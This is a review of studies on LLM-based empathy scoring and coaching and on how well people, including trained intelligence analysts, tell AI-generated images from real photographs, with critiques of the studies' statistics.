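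Three experts, three LLMs and a varying number of crowd workers scored 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions from four established or new scoring frameworks, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the LLM used in the main comparison, it was 0.60, and between the experts and the crowd it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the values for the 21 questions have a median of 0.33.)

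The team compared the LLM with the median of three experts, but compared the experts with each other one to one. A median is steadier than any one expert's score, so the result does not mean that the LLM was a better judge than an expert. The comparison between the LLM and the crowd is fairer, because the team measured both against the same median.

The LLM's reliability also varied greatly by question. Its kappa was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which a reader can check by looking for questions. Its kappa was 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 for pairs of experts.

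A more basic question is whether experts are the right standard. For one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of nine questions, their ratings were closer to the crowd's than to the experts', with a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd and 0.11 with the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspected that both the crowd and the support-seekers were being generous. They may be right, but a reply that comforts someone has succeeded even if an expert would rate it lower.

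### Practising on a machine

People often rate LLMs' replies as more empathic than human ones, but they feel less heard once they learn that a machine wrote them. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) therefore used LLMs to coach people. In three four-minute chats, 968 Americans consoled an LLM playing someone who had, for example, lost a job or a parent.

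The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. A control group received no training between chats, a second group watched two videos totalling 92 seconds, a third received personal feedback from an LLM coach, and a fourth received both the videos and the coaching. An LLM scored the conversations on six behaviours, three desirable (such as validating emotions) and three undesirable (such as giving unsolicited advice).

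| Training | Gain in overall score, in standard deviations | Share who improved by more than measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | comparison group | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The coach clearly worked better than the videos overall, but the videos were just as good at stopping people from giving unwanted advice. Even with both kinds of training, only about a quarter of participants improved by more than measurement error could explain.

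People's self-rated empathy had almost no relationship with how well they expressed empathy. After their chats, 87% thought they had clearly shown understanding, while the LLM judge agreed in only 9% of cases. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect". Training didn't make people sound like chatbots. Participants used one of the coach's suggested phrases in full in only 1.3% of the coach-only group's conversations, and their messages remained much more varied than those of LLMs given the same task.

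GPT-4o both coached participants and scored their conversations using the same six criteria, so participants might have learned to raise their scores without becoming more comforting. To check, the team asked 150 other people to pick the more empathic of two conversations. They chose the one with the higher LLM score 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% at five points and 93% at ten.

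This supports the scoring but also suggests that the average improvement was modest. The coach raised scores by about 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues wrote that an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the raters' choices gives about 58%. The reported drop in dismissive replies is less certain than the other gains because Gemini had agreed poorly with experts on that question.

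The experiment's main limitation is that nobody in it consoled a real person. The chats were between strangers, and the scores came from a single session of about 20 minutes, so the results do not show whether the training lasts or helps with a friend or spouse.

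## AI-generated images, training and public advice, 2024–2026

Deep Angel and the deepfake videos altered parts of real recordings. By 2024, anyone could type a sentence and get an *AI-generated image*, a still picture that a model makes from scratch. Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion all rely on *diffusion models*, which are trained to remove random noise added to photographs. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a scene appears. At Northwestern, Groh's group switched the Detect Fakes website to these images and wrote a guide to the mistakes in them.

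### Five kinds of mistake

Negar Kamali, a doctoral student, led the work on *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024). Her co-authors were Karyn Nakamura, Angelos Chatzimparmpas, Jessica Hullman and Groh. The team generated 138 images, added nine from social media and 42 real photographs, and sorted the artifacts into five categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the guide |
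|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Bodies have extra, missing or merged parts | A couple's fingers merge into one another |
| Stylistic | The picture looks too glossy or cinematic, or its parts don't match | A woman's hair blows in the wind while everything else is still |
| Functional | Objects could not work, or people use them wrongly | A staircase has more steps on one side of a man than on the other |
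| Physical | Shadows, reflections or perspective are impossible | A man in short sleeves has a reflection in long sleeves |
| Sociocultural | The scene breaks social norms or contradicts history | Mourners wear bathing suits at a funeral |

In the guide, Kamali and her co-authors caution that real photographs can show these signs too. In one, Joe Biden's eyes look like black hollows because the resolution is low. Another shows a marble staircase in Florence, built in 1574, that looks as unusable as one generated by Midjourney. They therefore advise looking for several signs together. In their worked example, a picture of Bill Gates sitting sadly on the ground, the scene is odd but possible and the visible hand looks fine. But his legs merge, his pupils don't line up, and his ear differs from the one in a real photograph. They also recommend checks that don't depend on the picture's contents,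 such as a reverse image search to find where it first appeared.

Some signs of AI generation were already disappearing in 2024. The team prompted three generators for an image of a student in a Northwestern sweatshirt. A 2023 version of Stable Diffusion garbled the letters, its successor left out an "H", and the latest Midjourney spelled the name correctly but in an unusual font.

### How well people did in 2024

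In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Kamali and Groh's team tested how well people could tell AI-generated images from real photographs. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 visitors to Detect Fakes gave 749,828 answers. They saw one image at a time, said whether it was real, then learned the answer. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 AI-generated images. The team picked the AI-generated images from more than 3,000, choosing those that were hardest to identify at first glance.

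Participants were right about 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the real photographs. These averages leave out 72 images, nearly all of them AI-generated, that more than 90% of people got right. Including them would raise overall accuracy to about 78%.

People are right about three quarters of the time, but some accounts give a higher figure. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) put it at about five in six images, beyond what guessing would achieve, alongside the 76% and 74%. Marketplace's *A test to weed out AI-generated deepfake images* (2025) reported five in six as the average score. The number probably comes from a different result. When people had unlimited time, they did no better than guessing on only 17% of the AI-generated images, which leaves 83%, or about five in six. That is a share of images rather than of correct answers, and an image counts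 towards it even if only 55% of people recognised it as AI-generated.

Of the 15,205 visitors who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with the 1% expected from guessing. Visitors called 63% of images fake at first, but this bias toward "fake" shrank after a few answers.

After a visitor's fifth image, the site randomly limited how long each picture stayed on screen.

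| Viewing time | Accuracy on AI-generated images | Share of AI-generated images that fooled most people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 17% |

The site chose the viewing times at random, so the extra seconds must have caused the improvement. Accuracy on real photographs also rose, from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, but then levelled off, probably because real photographs don't have flaws like a warped tennis racket that a longer look can reveal in a fake.

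The effect of scene complexity is less clear. Kamali and colleagues concluded that busier scenes are easier to judge because they give the generator more chances to make mistakes. Accuracy on AI-generated images was lower for portraits (73%) than for full-body pictures (77%) and posed groups (76%), but it was also 73% for candid groups, the most complex scenes. The team left out the easiest images, which may have hidden part of the effect, since they had trouble generating anything but portraits without obvious flaws.

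Visitors' comments suggest that they looked for too narrow a range of errors. About 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned objects that could not work. When the researchers examined the 218 hardest images themselves, they found functional errors in 59% and anatomical ones in 51%.

For 39 of the prompts, the team generated 482 more images without choosing among them, and people found the hand-picked originals harder to identify as AI-generated than 408 of these. Kamali and colleagues described human curation as a bottleneck for anyone hoping to produce convincing fakes in bulk. Groh told Kellogg Insight that he expected a "deluge of AI slop" in 2025 but no deluge of photorealistic images. Curation may not take much work, though, because for 21 of the 39 prompts at least one unselected image was as convincing as the hand-picked one, and the team had usually made only about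 a dozen per prompt.

### Training intelligence analysts

The CHI paper ended with the question of whether training would help. Kamali, Hullman and Groh studied this question with Candice Rockell Gerstner of the National Security Agency in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). Their participants were 32 US government intelligence analysts.

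The team divided 97 images from the earlier experiment into two sets, A and B. Half of the images were portraits or full-body pictures and half were groups. Some analysts judged 40 images from set A, took a 30-minute training session, and then judged 40 from set B. The others started with B and finished with A. This crossover design is meant to keep a difference in difficulty between the sets from being mistaken for an effect of training. Groh gave the session remotely, using 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to explain the guide's five categories.

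Kamali and colleagues reported that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4) from a baseline of 72%, based on 2,544 judgments. They reported gains of 14.2 points (0.7 to 27.7) on real photographs and 4 points on AI-generated images, though the latter was not statistically significant. On these figures, the training mainly reduced how often analysts mistook real photographs for fakes.

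Those figures do not measure the effect of training, however. The team's regression implies these average scores:

| Order of the sets | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 72% | 73% | +1 point |
| B, then A | 68% | 78% | +10 points |

If training adds T points and set A is D points easier than set B, analysts who moved from B to A gain T + D, and those who moved from A to B gain T − D. The 9 points are the first change minus the second, (T + D) − (T − D) = 2D. Training cancels out, so the 9 points are twice the difference in difficulty between the sets. Averaging the two changes gives T, which is (10 + 1) / 2, or about 5.5 points.

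The same calculation gives a gain of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real photographs, the reverse of the published pattern. The average of two independent changes has half the margin of error of their difference, so the converted intervals are roughly 2 to 9 points overall, 3 to 13 on AI-generated images, and −4 to +10 on real photographs. The training helped analysts identify AI-generated images, but it is unclear whether it helped them recognise real photographs.

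Two of the robustness checks by Kamali and colleagues have the same flaw because they subtract one group's change from the other's. One check used a different kind of regression, and the other left out the five images that had also appeared in the training. The 39.8-point gain they reported for portraits probably also reflects which portraits were in each set. Their signal detection analysis is sounder because it averages the two groups. It shows that the analysts got better at telling real images from fake ones, with d′ rising by 0.36 (p = 0.003), and that they shifted slightly towards answering "AI", though this shift was not statistically significant.

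The analysts' comments also suggest that the training helped. Before it, they wrote things like "fingers" or "something looks off", and afterwards they noticed that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Accuracy rose on 65 of the 97 images, so the gain didn't depend on just a few.

The sample was small, with 32 people and only about ten in each subgroup. Analysts with no forensics experience gained 9.2 points, and those with more than a year of it gained 2.0. That difference may well be real, but the subgroups were too small to establish it. No group took the second test without training, so practice could account for some of the gain, although this is less likely because the recruits in Groh's deepfake video experiment did not improve with practice. The team tested the analysts only immediately after the session, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. All the images came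 from generators available in 2024.

### What a false positive costs

Groh said in Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) that recognising real images as real is "the hardest thing to do", and that training people to doubt everything is a problem.

Before training, the analysts recognised about 78% of AI-generated pictures and wrongly flagged about 36% of real photographs. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 pictures were fake, they would flag 39 fakes and 342 real photographs, so only about one flagged picture in ten would be fake. With an 8-point improvement on fakes, they would catch four more. With a 3-point improvement on real photographs, they would wrongly flag about 28 fewer, and with a 14-point improvement, about 135 fewer.

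Wrongly flagging a real picture as AI-generated wastes time and can do worse harm. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge led Network Rail to stop trains for inspections, which delayed 32 services. Someone who had learned to dismiss such pictures might also dismiss a real picture of a damaged bridge.

Other groups' training has had this drawback. As Kamali and colleagues recount, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught people to recognise GAN-generated faces, either by pointing out artifacts or by showing how a generator makes faces. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on fake faces and fell by 5 on real ones. In a test where half the faces are fake, overall accuracy would rise by about 7.5 points. Among the 1,000 pictures above, people with this training would catch ten more fakes but wrongly flag about 48 more real pictures,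 lowering overall accuracy by almost 4 points. Face training also improved detection of fakes but reduced accuracy on real faces in two other 2025 studies, one by Rehman and colleagues with online workers and one by Gray and colleagues with people exceptionally good at recognising faces.

Kamali and colleagues presented their own training as an exception, and suggested that its more numerous and varied examples were the reason. The corrected figures can't support that claim. A gain of 3 points on real photographs is better than a loss of 5, but the interval around that gain includes a loss of 4.

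Findings are more consistent on how to teach people to spot fakes. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2026) compared several kinds of lesson on diffusion-model images and found that pointing out artifacts in example pictures was among the most effective. Bray and colleagues had earlier found that a written checklist without pictures produced no significant improvement.

### "Not doomed" or "going blind"

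Groh's public advice follows from these experiments. He told Kellogg Insight in August 2026 that people are "not doomed" to be unable to tell real from fake. He recommended looking for a few seconds longer, which has the best evidence, and "playing around with these tools". The evidence for the second suggestion is much weaker, because analysts who often used generative AI started out only about four points more accurate than those who rarely did, and frequent users may differ in other ways. Groh also favours rules on when and how creators must disclose that an image is fake. He thinks people need to learn to spot fakes themselves until such rules exist.

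Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor and one of the best-known experts on faked media, is much gloomier. In July 2026, WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* reported that he no longer trusts his own eyes to verify images or video. He has begun to fail his own tests, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities*, a summary of a New York Times profile.

The two disagree less than these quotations suggest. Farid told WBUR (2025) that people could no longer "reliably" tell real still images from fake ones, which is consistent with their being wrong about one image in four. In the part of the Times profile quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026), he was still confident that he could solve almost any case with forensic tools, some of which detect the faint colour changes that a heartbeat causes in a face. But he worried that an investigation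 takes far longer than a fake takes to spread.

The choice of pictures explains some of the remaining gap. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) reported that 165 people were just 54% accurate, taking about seven seconds per image. Haste can't be the main reason for the low accuracy, because Groh's visitors reached 72% after one second. Pavão chose 120 difficult cases, mostly simple portraits, which also gave Groh's visitors trouble. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' participants were near chance on still images of faces, too. People can therefore do little better than chance on plain portraits and still do fairly well on a picture of someone playing tennis.

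In 2024, people were much better than chance at telling real from fake in a varied set of images. The evidence doesn't settle how well they can do now, because Farid is talking about the fakes of 2026 and Groh's two experiments used older generators. Early in 2026, Groh had ChatGPT make two pictures of a man with celebrities, one with Bruce Springsteen and a guitar, the other on a tennis court with Federer and Nadal. He noticed misplaced fret markers in the first and warped racket strings in the second, but he already knew the pictures were fake. Repeating the 2024 experiment with current generators would be a proper test, and Groh already has the website for it.

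How suspicious people should be depends on how common fakes are, which neither man's experiments measure. Farid estimates that half of the widely viewed content online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Chen's training would be well worth its extra false positives if that were true of the pictures people see, but it would do more harm than good if the share were closer to one in twenty.
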